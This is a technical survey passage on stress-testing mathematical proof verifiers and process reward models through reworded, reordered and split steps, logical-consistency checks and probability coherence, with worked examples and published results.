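Thomas and Thomas flagged a rewrite as faulty if most models judged the original correctly but the rewrite wrongly. They applied this check to MathCheck, a benchmark introduced in *Is Your Model Really a Good Math Reasoner?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that includes reworded versions of school word problems. Using four models and requiring at least three to show this pattern, they flagged 4 of 129 groups (3.1%) for less than $10. Removing these groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

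The change in ranking is weaker evidence than it seems because the models differ by only one or two groups. After the removal, the percentages correspond to 119 consistent groups out of 125 for GPT-4o, and 120 and 121 for the two models that overtook it. GPT-4o had also given the expected answer on three of the four flagged rewrites. Removing items that most models fail puts a model that passed them at a disadvantage, whether or not the items were faulty.

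In one flagged case, the rewrite changed half an hour a day to 30 minutes a day, and all four models multiplied by 30 without converting the units. From this description, it could just as well be a fair rewrite that all four models got wrong. If verifiers share a weakness, this filter discards the cases that would reveal it.

The filter also missed four faulty rewrites that Thomas and Thomas found when they read 40 of the MathCheck groups themselves. In one, a reader who follows the new wording literally gets a weight of 998 instead of 498. The models had given the expected answer anyway. Unsolved problems add a further difficulty because nobody knows the expected answer.

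Human audit is still needed to check all the other tests of whether a rewrite is faithful. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) had two language models paraphrase whole proofs, then used a program to compare the paraphrases with the originals. Of the 2,976 paraphrases, 96.4% kept every number and symbol, and the rest differed only in formatting. Such a comparison is easy to run and would catch changed numbers, such as 4 and 6 becoming 8 and 3, but it would miss an "if" that became "exactly when". They therefore also read 100 pairs and found no change of meaning.

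### Correcting the floor on errors

If a rewrite is faithful and the verdict flips, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. If the rewrite is unfaithful, the correct label may change too, so both verdicts can be right. Let d be the share of pairs that flip, and let v be an upper bound on the share of all pairs with an unfaithful rewrite. Even if every unfaithful pair flips, at least a share d − v of all pairs are both faithful and flipped. Each of these has one wrong verdict out of two, so at least (d − v)/2 of all verdicts are wrong.

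In the earlier example, 24 of 200 pairs (12%) flipped. If at most 5% of the rewrites are unfaithful, both verdicts may be correct in up to 10 of those pairs. The other 14 pairs each contain a wrong verdict, so at least 14 of the 400 verdicts (3.5%) are wrong. If every rewrite were faithful, that minimum would be 6%. If the unfaithful rate v is as large as the flip rate d, the minimum is zero, and the flips don't show that any verdict is wrong.

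The worst case is plausible. A perfect verifier flips exactly when a rewrite changes the label, so nearly all of a very good verifier's flips come from unfaithful rewrites.

The result depends on how precisely the tester knows v, the share of unfaithful rewrites, and a small audit leaves v uncertain. Another language model spot-checked 40 rewrites in Feng's benchmark and found 39 valid. That suggests v is 2.5%, but one fault in 40 is compatible with a v of up to about 11% at 95% confidence. For a verifier with a 12% flip rate, the floor is 4.75% if v is 2.5%, but under half a percent if v is at that upper limit. An audit of 100 pairs that finds no faults, like that of Gui and colleagues, limits v to about 3% and gives a floor of 4.5%. To claim that v is at most 5%, a tester needs about 60 audited pairs without a fault.

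Auditing only the flips often takes less work. Unfaithful rewrites among the stable pairs don't affect the floor, so a mathematician can read the 24 flipped pairs, discard those whose two versions differ in substance, and count one error for each remaining pair. Deciding whether two texts make the same argument is usually easier than deciding whether the argument is valid, but for a hard paper it still takes someone who understands the subject.

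### How often rewording changes a verdict on a known theorem

In their main experiment, Thomas and Thomas test general language models that answer "true" or "false" to single statements. The experiment doesn't test step verifiers or proof graders, but it has more controls than most work on rewording.

A simple count of consistent answers mostly reflects accuracy. DeepSeek V3 was right on 96.4% of items and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 86.0%, a gap of about 10 points. They got every version right for 82% and 50% of theorems, a gap of 32 points. If errors fell at random over six versions, the gap would be even wider, with expected shares of about 80% (0.964⁶) and 40% (0.86⁶). Thomas and Thomas confirmed this by shuffling each model's errors across the items. The shuffling did not reproduce the clustering of errors, since a model that failed one version of a theorem was unusually likely to fail another.

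To remove the effect of difficulty, they looked only at the 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in canonical form (the standard wording), and they left out rewordings that their filter had flagged. The share of these theorems for which at least one rewording led to a wrong answer ranged from 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which their summary gives as "5% to 42%". These rates are per theorem, over several rewordings, so if rewordings failed independently, a failure chance of about 9% each would be enough to produce the 42%.

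Random sampling explains little of this. With each answer sampled eight times, Haiku reliably got at least one rewording wrong for 35.4% of the theorems counted as known to it. Including unstable answers raised the figure only to 37.5%. On a larger set of 103 theorems, the lowest and highest rates among the models were similar, at 9.5% and 41.7%, but that set includes the original 50, so it isn't an independent replication. The models in between were too close to rank.

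More accurate models flipped their verdicts less often, with a rank correlation of −0.57 between accuracy on the standard wording and flip rate. The conference abstract of *FormInv* describes flips as "largely orthogonal to accuracy", but the full paper says they still track capability. The correlation fits the full paper's description better, although with nine models a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

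Rewording caused more false rejects than false accepts in Thomas and Thomas's experiment, which also included a false variant of each theorem, made for example by dropping a hypothesis. Under at least one rewording, Haiku accepted 14.6% of the false statements it had correctly rejected and rejected 39.6% of the true ones it had accepted. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 6.7% and 12.8%. If step verifiers behave the same way, most flips would be rejections of correct steps, which is annoying for the user but safer than accepting wrong ones.

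The choice of rewrites also affects which model looks more stable. When the rewrite reversed a comparison, for example by changing √x ≥ 0 to 0 ≤ √x, Sonnet failed 16.7% of the items and GPT-4o failed none. When it replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10% and Sonnet failed 6%. These rates are uncertain because the groups are small, with only 24 comparison items.

None of this carries over directly to open problems, because selecting theorems that a model already judges correctly requires labels. Without them, a tester can measure only how often verdicts change.

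### Verifiers that translate each step into Lean

Instead of judging prose, a verifier could translate each step into Lean and accept the step if Lean does. Rewording a step can still change the verdict, because a language model does the translating.

Feng and colleagues tested whether rewording a theorem statement changes the meaning of its Lean translation, using four OpenAI models and three smaller open ones. They compared the Lean versions of the original and reworded statements by searching for a proof of each from the other. Finding both proofs shows that the versions are equivalent, but a failed search doesn't show that they differ. For the OpenAI models, 19% to 56% of pairs were proved equivalent, depending on the model and the set of problems. On olympiad problems, renaming concepts gave the lowest rate, about 5%. On undergraduate theorems, replacing "if … then" with "whenever" gave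 the lowest rate, 25%. Repeated requests with identical text gave identical output, so chance did not cause these results.

These figures reflect bad translation more than changing verdicts. Most mismatches involved Lean code that did not compile, often because the model had invented the name of a library function. For o3 on the undergraduate set, both versions compiled in 14.3% of pairs, exactly one in 8.5%, and neither in 77%. A verifier that rejected everything that failed to compile would therefore change its verdict on 8.5% of these pairs and reject both versions in most of the others. A pair can count as equivalent only if both versions compile, which happened in at most 21% of pairs, so the published equivalence rate of 56% cannot describe the same pairs.

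Gui and colleagues translated whole proofs, using seven models. They counted a translation as a success if Lean accepted it and a language model judged that it matched the written statement and proof. On 244 competition problems, ProofBridge, a model built for this task, succeeded on 21.3% in the original wording and 17.6% in two of the four paraphrased styles. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B improved with paraphrasing, from 1.2% to 12.7%. Paraphrasing also changed which model had the highest success rate. In a further check with eight translations per input, the style still had a small effect beyond random variation.

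Their second experiment, which is relevant to silent repair, checked whether translations kept 2,637 small edits to statements and proofs. Each edit changed a number, reversed a symbol or deleted a justification. For edits to numbers and symbols inside proofs, the five models not built for the task kept the edit in only 6.3% of the cases where the outcome was clear, and restored the original in the rest. ProofBridge kept 41.8%. One edited proof had a step rewriting 4 as 5², but ProofBridge produced Lean code for 4 = 2². All the models kept edits to the theorem statement more often than edits to the proof. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, and the models might keep more edits if asked to preserve errors.

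A verifier built on such a translator can accept an invalid step if the translator repairs it before Lean checks it. Renaming or rephrasing the step may not expose this, because the translator can make the same repair in every version. The verdict then stays the same even though it is wrong.

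## Do verdicts survive reordering the steps or splitting them more finely?

Besides renaming and rephrasing, a tester can reorder steps or split them into smaller ones. Reordering can leave all the labels unchanged, provided each step still comes after the steps it depends on. Splitting needs a different rule, because a valid step can be split into smaller steps that are not all valid.

### Which steps can move

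A dependency graph has an arrow from each step to every step that uses it. For proof A it looks like this:

step 1 → step 3 ← step 2

Step 3 uses the factor of 3 from step 1 and the factor of 2 from step 2, so it has to come last. Steps 1 and 2 don't use each other, so they can swap, which leaves two allowed orders out of six. A reordering preserves the labels if each step still comes after everything it uses, because the step's claim then follows from the same grounds as before.

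Some swaps that are logically valid still require rewording. Step 2 reads "At least one of them is even", where "them" refers to the factors named in step 1. If step 2 goes first, the tester has to write "one of the three factors" instead. Temporary assumptions also limit where a step can go. A step that holds only in the case where n is even must stay in that case, even if it uses no other step. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, therefore keep two graphs of a proof, one showing which claims each part uses and the other showing which assumptions it inherits.

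The tester has to match verdicts by the content of each step. Suppose a verifier rejects whichever step of proof A comes second. Swapping the steps then flips the verdicts on both the evenness step and the divisibility-by-3 step, but a tester who compared verdicts position by position would see no change.

### Verifiers that look for the first error

Many process reward models learn from labels that mark only the first incorrect step, because after an error it is unclear what would make a later step correct (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead labels each prefix, meaning the question and all the steps up to a certain point. A prefix is correct if it contains no error, so the first incorrect prefix ends at the first error.

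Reordering steps can change prefix labels. Suppose a flawed proof A opens with the false claim that one of the three factors is divisible by 5, then correctly says that one of them is even. Both prefixes contain the error. If the evenness step goes first, the prefix ending there is correct. A prefix verifier should therefore score the evenness step low in the original order and high when it comes first. In a valid proof, every prefix is correct in every allowed order, so the labels don't change, but on an open problem the tester doesn't know whether the proof is valid. The tester can still compare the scores after the last step, because the full proof contains the same errors in any order.

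Some PRMs instead define the score after step t as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far, as in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026). An allowed reordering can legitimately change this score too, because a solution that has completed the hard part is more likely to reach the correct answer than one that has completed only the easy part.

A verifier that outputs the first incorrect step needs its own consistency rule. Suppose it outputs step X for the original order and a different step Y for the new one. Each output implies that the given step is incorrect and that every step before it is correct. The outputs can both be true if X comes before Y in the original order and Y comes before X in the new one, since X and Y may then both be incorrect. Otherwise, one output implies that a step is correct and the other implies that the same step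 is incorrect. An output of no errors conflicts with any output that reports an error.

This rule is weaker than requiring a verdict on every step. A verifier that always flags the first line would flag step 1 of proof A, then step 2 after the swap, and pass.

### When a finer version is no longer the same step

Suppose a tester replaces one step with several finer ones that start from the same grounds and end in the same claim. If every finer step is valid, the original claim follows from its grounds, so the original step is valid too. The converse fails, because the split can introduce a false claim. The last step of proof A might become:

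1. 2 and 3 both divide the product.
2. Whenever two numbers divide an integer, their product divides it too.
3. So 6 divides the product.

The second line is the mistake in proof B. The original step avoids this mistake because it uses the fact that 2 and 3 are coprime. A verifier that accepts the original step and rejects the second line is correct in both cases.

The test should therefore check whether a verifier that accepts every finer step also accepts the original. If it doesn't, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. If the verifier accepts the original but rejects a finer step, someone has to read that step before counting an error.

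Even the implication from accepting every finer step to accepting the original can fail if the verifier judges how well a step is justified. Suppose the original step is only "so the product is divisible by 6", and a strict verifier rejects it for not stating that 2 and 3 are coprime. If the finer version states this, the verifier can accept every line without contradiction.

Splitting the existing text without adding any avoids both problems. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this by repeatedly dividing a solution into two consecutive parts. Very short pieces may give a verifier little to judge, and *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a step verifier that joins any step of fewer than 12 tokens (words or parts of words) to the next one.

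Adding detail can itself be a check. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had a language-model agent expand each step into a full derivation and treat a failure to do so as a sign of a gap. The agent rejected some valid proofs because they lacked reasons that specialists leave out. One proof inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix known to be positive semi-definite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, which have no inverse, so the agent had found a missing assumption, but experts in that area take the entries to be positive without being told.

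### Extra steps change the total

Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects each correct step with probability 2%, independently, and a proof passes only if every step does. A valid proof of 10 steps passes with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If a tester splits each step into three valid ones, the proof passes with probability 0.98³⁰, or 55%. The pass rate drops because the verifier has three times as many chances to wrongly reject a step, even though its error rate per step is the same.

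To keep the pass rate at 82%, the false-reject rate would have to fall to about 0.67% per step. It may well fall, since smaller steps should be easier to check. The pass rate also drops less if the errors cluster, for example because one unfamiliar notation causes most of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses the same trade-off for a fixed amount of checking effort. Every local check has to succeed, and each gets only part of the effort, so splitting helps only if each part is much easier to check than the whole.

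A low pass rate on long proofs in general is weaker evidence of false rejects, because long proofs also contain more real errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that if errors occur at a constant rate per step, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. At a rate of 2%, 45% of 30-step proofs would contain an error. Splitting a valid proof into smaller valid steps avoids this ambiguity, because any extra rejections must be wrong.

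Averaging the step scores creates a different problem, because padding can raise the average. If four steps average 0.80, adding two sentences that restate earlier results, each scored 0.95, raises the average to 0.85. In general, if the old scores stay the same, adding m steps with an average of b to k steps with an average of a changes the average by m(b − a)/(k + m) and cannot raise the minimum. The product falls by about 10% in this example, since 0.95² is about 0.90.

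### Stress-testing process reward models

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested both reordering steps and splitting them more finely. Llama-3-70B, an open general-purpose model, wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematical problems, from school word problems to competition questions. In half of the 5,000 solutions, the same model inserted an error near the middle, such as a reversed sign, and carried it through to a wrong answer. Removing unusable solutions left 4,687.

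They changed the solutions in three ways. Step inflation inserts restatements such as "Let me restate what we have so far". Reordering moves steps only where a dependency graph allows it. In their example, a solution computes a = 2·3 = 6 and b = 5 − 1 = 4 and then adds them, so the first two steps can be swapped. The third change adds phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

They ran five process reward models on the results and scored each solution by its mean step score. For comparison, they prompted the smaller Llama-3-8B to act as a critic and give each whole solution a 1 or a 0.

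The first measure is the drop in the correlation between a solution's score and its correctness. It needs labels, so it can't be used on unsolved problems. The labels came from checking final answers, so a solution with a wrong step and a right answer counts as correct. The second measure, the inflation rate, needs no labels. It is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value. Both measures apply to whole solutions, so they don't show how often the verdict on a single step changed.

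| Model | Correlation before | Drop after inserting steps | Drop after reordering | Inflation rate, inserting | Inflation rate, reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
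| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | not given | not given |

Reordering had a larger effect than inserted steps on Math-Shepherd and Skywork, while the reverse was true for the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Stock phrases had little effect, lowering the correlation by at most 0.020. RLHFlow looks the most robust, but its scores were only weakly related to correctness even before the changes. The critic's verdicts also hardly changed, perhaps partly because each is a 0 or a 1 and can't shift by small amounts as an average can.

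For Math-Shepherd, inserting neutral filler lowered the correlation by only 0.012, so the effect of restatements isn't just a reaction to extra text. Shihab and colleagues also describe a control with unrestricted shuffling but give no result for it, so it's hard to tell whether the models react any less to an allowed order than to one that breaks the argument.

The inflation rate, the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10%, is a rough measure. A rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts, but a solution that starts at 0.92 can't count, because a 10% rise would take its score past 1. Falls don't count either. When Shihab and colleagues inserted steps, Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027 even though 22.4% of solutions gained more than 10%. A higher score also isn't a mistake if the solution is correct.

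These choices help explain an apparent conflict with *Reward Under Attack*, which found that wordier text moved the same Qwen model's scores by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions. *Reward Under Attack* used the lowest step score instead of the mean, and an absolute threshold instead of a relative one. A rise from 0.50 to 0.56 would therefore count as stable in its test but as inflation in Shihab and colleagues' test. It also added redundant language, whereas Shihab and colleagues inserted whole steps.

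### Faulty reorderings and two theorems

Three annotators checked a sample of 500 changed solutions. They judged 11.3% of the reordered solutions invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with inserted steps. A likely cause is that the dependency graphs tracked variables and definitions. In proof A, step 3 uses no variable defined in an earlier step, so a program that tracked only these would allow step 3 to come first. The annotators also found that 5.9% of the reordered solutions no longer gave the same final answer, although the method was supposed to preserve it.

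Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions that the annotators found, but the annotators read only 500, and the rest presumably contain faulty reorderings at a similar rate. Even if every faulty reordering raised the score, subtracting 11.3 points would leave Math-Shepherd with an inflation rate of 21.5% and Skywork with 18.9%. If a third of the sample was reordered, the true share of faulty reorderings could be as high as 17%, which would leave Math-Shepherd with about 16%. Most of Math-Shepherd's score changes therefore probably come from allowed reorderings. However, these changes don't show how an ordinary reordering would affect the score, because two of the three reordering strategies moved the step that the model scored highest to the front or the back.

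Some score changes after reordering may not be mistakes. Suppose a solution has four steps, the only error is in step 2, and step 3 doesn't use step 2. A perfect prefix verifier scores the steps 1, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.25. Swapping steps 2 and 3 changes the scores to 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.50. A correct solution scores 1 throughout in either order. The average prefix score is therefore a poor basis for a reordering test unless the solution is known to be correct.

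The two theorems in the paper explain less than Shihab and colleagues claim. The first is the averaging formula above, which assumes that inserted steps leave the other scores unchanged. A PRM computes each score from everything before it, so an inserted sentence can affect every later score. If the original scores also shift by c on average, the mean changes by [m(b − a) + kc]/(k + m). In the earlier example, a fall of 0.075 in each original score would cancel the gain from the restatements.

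Shihab and colleagues attribute Math-Shepherd's lower average to low scores on the restatements, but lower scores on the original steps would also reduce the average. Their reordering results show that context affects step scores, because reordering the steps couldn't change the average if every step kept its score.

The second theorem is that adding noise to the scores weakens their correlation with correctness. If the original scores have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation t, the correlation is multiplied by s/√(s² + t²). This assumes that the noise averages zero and is unrelated to both the scores and correctness. For such noise to explain Math-Shepherd's fall from 0.381 to 0.229, its variance would have to be about 1.8 times that of the original scores.

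Their plot of Math-Shepherd's scores doesn't fit that assumption. After reordering, scores rise for corrupted solutions but stay roughly the same for correct ones, so the change depends on correctness. Shihab and colleagues present the plot as what the theorem predicts, but pure noise would move the scores of both kinds of solution up and down. The shift could be a serious fault in Math-Shepherd, but a perfect prefix verifier can produce the same pattern, as in the four-step example. Comparing the scores of individual steps by content, on correct solutions only, would help separate the two explanations.

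### Judging steps separately or together

A verifier can judge all the steps of a solution in one call or each step in a separate call. Each step's correct label is the same either way, so a different verdict is a flip, provided the separate call includes the context the step needs. The published comparisons measure accuracy and don't count these flips.

In Pseudo-Formalization, a method from Barkallah and colleagues, a language model rewrites a proof as modules, each with stated premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. For the last step of proof B, the premises would be that 4 and 6 divide the product, and the conclusion would be that 24 does. Another model call checks each module, assuming that the earlier results the module uses are correct. A final call, the calibrator, reads the reported errors and decides which of the original steps are incorrect.

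Restating the premises makes it easier to notice when a proof relies on a claim that hasn't been established. In one olympiad solution, an earlier result showed that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero elements had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The module placed the two statements side by side, and the verifier detected the error.

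Barkallah and colleagues compared Pseudo-Formalization with a single call to the same model, which judged the whole text at once. On Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written competition solutions with 1,860 labelled steps, both approaches found around 90% of the incorrect steps when a flag from any of eight runs was enough to count a step as incorrect, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors later disclosed, it found more of the known errors, though both approaches missed roughly 40%.

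The third test used 16 research-level proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors. A single run of Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of them, while judging the whole proof found 54%. That is a difference of about three errors, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The share of reports that were right was similar, at 77% for Pseudo-Formalization and 76% for judging the whole proof.

Splitting alone doesn't explain the gains. When Barkallah and colleagues dropped the rewriting and judged each original step in its own call, with the full solution as context, the verifier flagged fewer steps. It took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many incorrect steps as one joint call. Mahdavi and colleagues similarly found that marking steps separately did not improve whole-proof grades.

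Showing the verifier only the problem and one step was worse still. Part of this loss comes from the labels, since Hard2Verify counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, and a verifier can't detect that without seeing the earlier steps.

Much of the method's performance also depends on the calibrator. When the calibrator had to accept every reported error as real, the method did worse than a single joint call. In the full method, it regrades every original step and can add errors that the module checks missed, so the results reflect both separate and joint judgement.

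Sun's experiment gives a somewhat better result for separate judgement, on a much smaller sample. The same model, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, judged 21 research-level proofs in several ways. It got an average of 15.33 right when it read each proof as a whole and 18 when it judged one sentence at a time. The agent that expanded every step also got 18, catching all 10 invalid proofs but rejecting 3 of the 11 valid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right from a single prompt asking for flaws or gaps. Sun suspects the model had already seen material about these proofs, but the result could also mean that the model and the prompt matter more than the splitting.

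Nie and colleagues independently tested Pseudo-Formalization on Hard2Verify, using the open model gpt-oss-120b and scoring accept-or-reject verdicts on whole solutions. With a threshold that allowed 5% of valid solutions to be rejected, repeated runs of the method rejected 89.6% of the invalid ones, while voting on the whole text with the same model rejected 69.2%. With no false rejections allowed, whole-text voting rejected 60.9% of the invalid solutions, but Pseudo-Formalization rejected none, presumably because at least one valid solution had drawn as many rejections as any invalid one.

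Nie and colleagues' remedy is to give every reported error a second check. One model call searches part of the solution for possible errors, and further calls check whether each reported error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Every call includes the full solution, because judging a part without its context can produce false alarms. Adding the second check to Pseudo-Formalization raised the share of invalid solutions rejected to 94.4% at a false-reject rate of 5%, and to 92.6% at a rate of zero. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for the evaluation. In their own system, splitting solutions more finely also helped, mostly in the first two rounds of division.

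## What does checking logically linked claims together add?

A verifier that accepts everything passes every invariance test, because its verdict never changes. But it fails a sensitivity test, in which the tester changes a step so that the original and changed versions cannot both be correct, then checks that the verifier does not accept both. For example, the tester can replace a claim with its negation. A claim and its negation are linked claims, which are claims whose truth values constrain one another.

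*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) distinguishes incorrect predictions, which disagree with the known truth, from inconsistent ones, which break a known rule. One of its rules, for models that label pairs of sentences, is that if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. For example, "n is divisible by 4" entails "n is even", which contradicts "n is odd", so a model that recognises both relations should also find that "n is divisible by 4" contradicts "n is odd".

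### Seven relations and their exceptions

Whether a rule like this applies to a step verifier depends on what its verdicts are about.

| Relation | If the verdict means "true" | If it means "follows from the premises" | If it means "adequately justified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never accept both a claim and its negation | Holds | Holds if the premises are consistent | Holds if the premises are consistent |
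| Never reject both a claim and its negation | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Accept "A and B" exactly when accepting A and accepting B | Holds | Holds | Can fail for many claims |
| Accept "if A then C" after accepting "if A then B" and "if B then C" | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Keep accepting a conclusion after adding a premise | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Give "if A then B" and "if not B then not A" the same verdict | Holds | Holds | Fails |
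| Accept an instance after accepting the general lemma | Holds | Holds | Usually holds |

A verifier that judges truth should accept exactly one of a claim and its negation. For example, it should accept that the product of four consecutive integers is always one less than a perfect square, since n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)², and reject the claim that at least one such product is not. A verifier that judges whether a claim follows from what is known can rightly reject both a claim and its negation. If we know only that n is even, it doesn't follow that n is divisible by 4, or that it isn't.

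The tester also has to negate claims correctly. "Every product of four consecutive integers is divisible by 48" and "no product of four consecutive integers is divisible by 48" are easy to mistake for negations of each other, but both are false. The first fails because 1·2·3·4 = 24 is not divisible by 48, and the second fails because 5·6·7·8 = 1,680 is.

The conjunction "n is divisible by 8 and by 3" is true exactly when both parts are, and it follows from given premises exactly when both parts do. Adequate justification doesn't always follow this rule if "adequate" means convincing enough. A referee can find each of 200 lemmas convincing and still suspect that one of them is wrong. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after authors who stand by every sentence of a book but apologise in the preface for its errors.

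Implications chain in the same way. If n is divisible by 12, it is divisible by 4, and if n is divisible by 4, then n² is divisible by 16. So if n is divisible by 12, n² is divisible by 16. But when a chain is long, jumping from its start to its end isn't justified, even if every step in between is. Every theorem follows from the axioms by a series of tiny steps, but nobody would accept "by the axioms, Fermat's Last Theorem holds" as a proof. For example, under the labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), which describes a process reward model for several subjects, the labeller marks a step as bad if verifying it takes extensive effort.

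Adding a premise can't undo a valid inference. If n is divisible by 12, then it is divisible by 4, and this still holds if n is also divisible by 5. But a grader may object to an extra premise that nobody has proved, and a verifier that scores prefixes should reject every prefix that contains a false premise. Removing a premise can make a valid inference invalid, because the conclusion may depend on it.

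The contrapositive of "if n² is even, then n is even" is "if n is odd, then n² is odd". The two claims are equivalent, but a strict marker might ask for a reason for the first, while the second follows immediately from (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1.

Finally, a general lemma implies each of its instances. Proof A shows that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive integers, so 6 divides 1,000·1,001·1,002. The instance must meet the lemma's conditions. "If p divides ab, then p divides a or b" is true for primes, so its failure for p = 6 doesn't contradict it. If the verifier can see the lemma's proof, an instance is as well justified as the lemma.

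### When a claim and its negation both follow

Proof by contradiction breaks the most obvious of these rules. Let R be the statement that every integer divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24, which is the inference proof B relies on. Here is a proof that R is false:

1. Suppose R is true.
2. Both 4 and 6 divide 12, so by R, 24 divides 12.
3. But 24 is larger than 12, so 24 does not divide 12.
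4. This is a contradiction, so R is false.

Steps 2 and 3 make opposite claims, but both follow from their context. A verifier that judges only whether a step follows from its context should accept both, and a tester would be wrong to count this as an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the context. Read literally, this definition makes step 2 an error because 24 does not divide 12, even though the proof is valid.

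The tester can avoid the problem by moving the assumption into the claim. Because R is false, "if R is true, then 24 divides 12" is correct, and its negation, "R is true and 24 does not divide 12", is wrong. A verifier should accept the first and reject the second, as in the ordinary case. "If R is true, then 24 does not divide 12" is also correct, but it isn't the negation of the original claim.

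A mathematician working on an open problem may reason for pages from a hypothetical counterexample. If a verifier accepts both a claim and its negation in that reasoning, either it has made a mistake or the premises contradict each other. Such a contradiction may be what the mathematician is trying to prove.

### Catching proof B with the number 12

A verifier that accepts the last step of proof B because its conclusion is true will probably also accept every faithful rewording of that step. To expose the mistake, a tester has to test the inference separately from that conclusion.

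The tester can do this by asking the verifier to check R and then one instance of it, such as "12 is divisible by 4 and by 6, hence by 24." If the verifier accepts R and rejects the instance, its verdicts are inconsistent. Accepting R was the mistake, because 12 is not divisible by 24. The tester therefore learns that R is false, which a change of verdict between two wordings of R would not show.

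The check must ask the verifier about R, because a verifier that accepts the step in proof B and rejects the inference for 12 may still be consistent if it judges only whether each conclusion is true. The product of four consecutive integers is always divisible by 24, and 12 is not such a product.

A counterexample is easy to find here. The integers divisible by both 4 and 6 are the multiples of 12, and every other one isn't a multiple of 24. A random instance therefore has a 50% chance of being a counterexample, and five random instances have a 97% chance of including at least one. Other false lemmas are true for many instances before the first counterexample. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but gives 41² at n = 40. The check also misses the error if the verifier accepts the false claim that 24 divides 12, because its verdicts then don't conflict.

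The smallest number of linked verdicts that would have to change to remove all contradictions is a lower bound on the number of errors, but those verdicts may not be the wrong ones. If a verifier accepts R and its instance that 24 divides 12, but rejects the instance that 24 divides 36, changing the rejection to an acceptance would remove the contradiction. Yet the rejection was correct, and the other two verdicts were wrong.

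### When the verdicts are probabilities

If a verifier's scores are probabilities of truth, the scores for a claim and its negation should sum to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies this check to models that forecast events, not to step verifiers. One of its two measures of inconsistency is named after arbitrage, or riskless profit. For example, a model that gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.5 can be treated as willing to pay those prices for two tickets, each worth 1 if its statement is true. Someone who sells it both tickets collects 1.20 and pays out 1 whichever statement is true, for a sure profit of 0.20. If the scores are instead probabilities that a claim *follows* from the premises, they can sum to less than 1, because the premises may imply neither the claim nor its negation.

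Similarly, the probability that every step in a proof is correct cannot exceed the probability that its least likely step is correct. A verifier is incoherent if it gives each of 20 steps a probability of 0.95 but gives 0.99 to all 20 being correct.

If each of 20 steps has a 0.95 probability of being correct, the probability that all 20 are correct can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if the steps are either all correct or all wrong. It is 0 if exactly one step is always wrong and each of the 20 is equally likely to be the one. If the steps are independent, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. In general, with step probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, the probability that all k steps are correct is at least p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1), or 0 if that is negative, and at most the smallest pᵢ. The range narrows as the step probabilities approach 1. For 20 steps at 0.99, it runs from 0.80 to 0.99.

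Applying this to a real process reward model takes care. One reason is that a model's score for the whole proof may be about the theorem instead of the argument. In proof B, the theorem deserves a probability of 1 and the last step a probability near 0, and these two probabilities are coherent.

The other is that the limit applies only to probabilities based on the same information, and a process reward model scores each step without seeing the later ones. Step 4 may give the reason for step 3, so a final score higher than the score for step 3 is not necessarily a mistake. To test coherence, the tester should show the verifier the complete proof each time and ask first whether one step is correct, then whether all of them are. If each score is instead the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the probability that the whole proof is correct must equal the product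 of the scores, which is about 0.36 for 20 steps at 0.95 each.

### From contradictions to error rates

Contradictions prove that an error exists, and *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) also uses them to estimate how often classifiers are wrong. Its main example is NELL, a system that collects facts and sorts noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". Several classifiers assess each phrase, and the phrases have no human labels.

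The method treats two things as unknown: the true category of each phrase, and the error rate of each classifier in each category. It then writes down rules that connect them to the classifiers' outputs:

1. If a classifier is not making an error, its output matches the truth, and if it is, its output is the opposite.
2. If two categories exclude each other, a classifier that outputs "city" for something that is really an animal is making an error.
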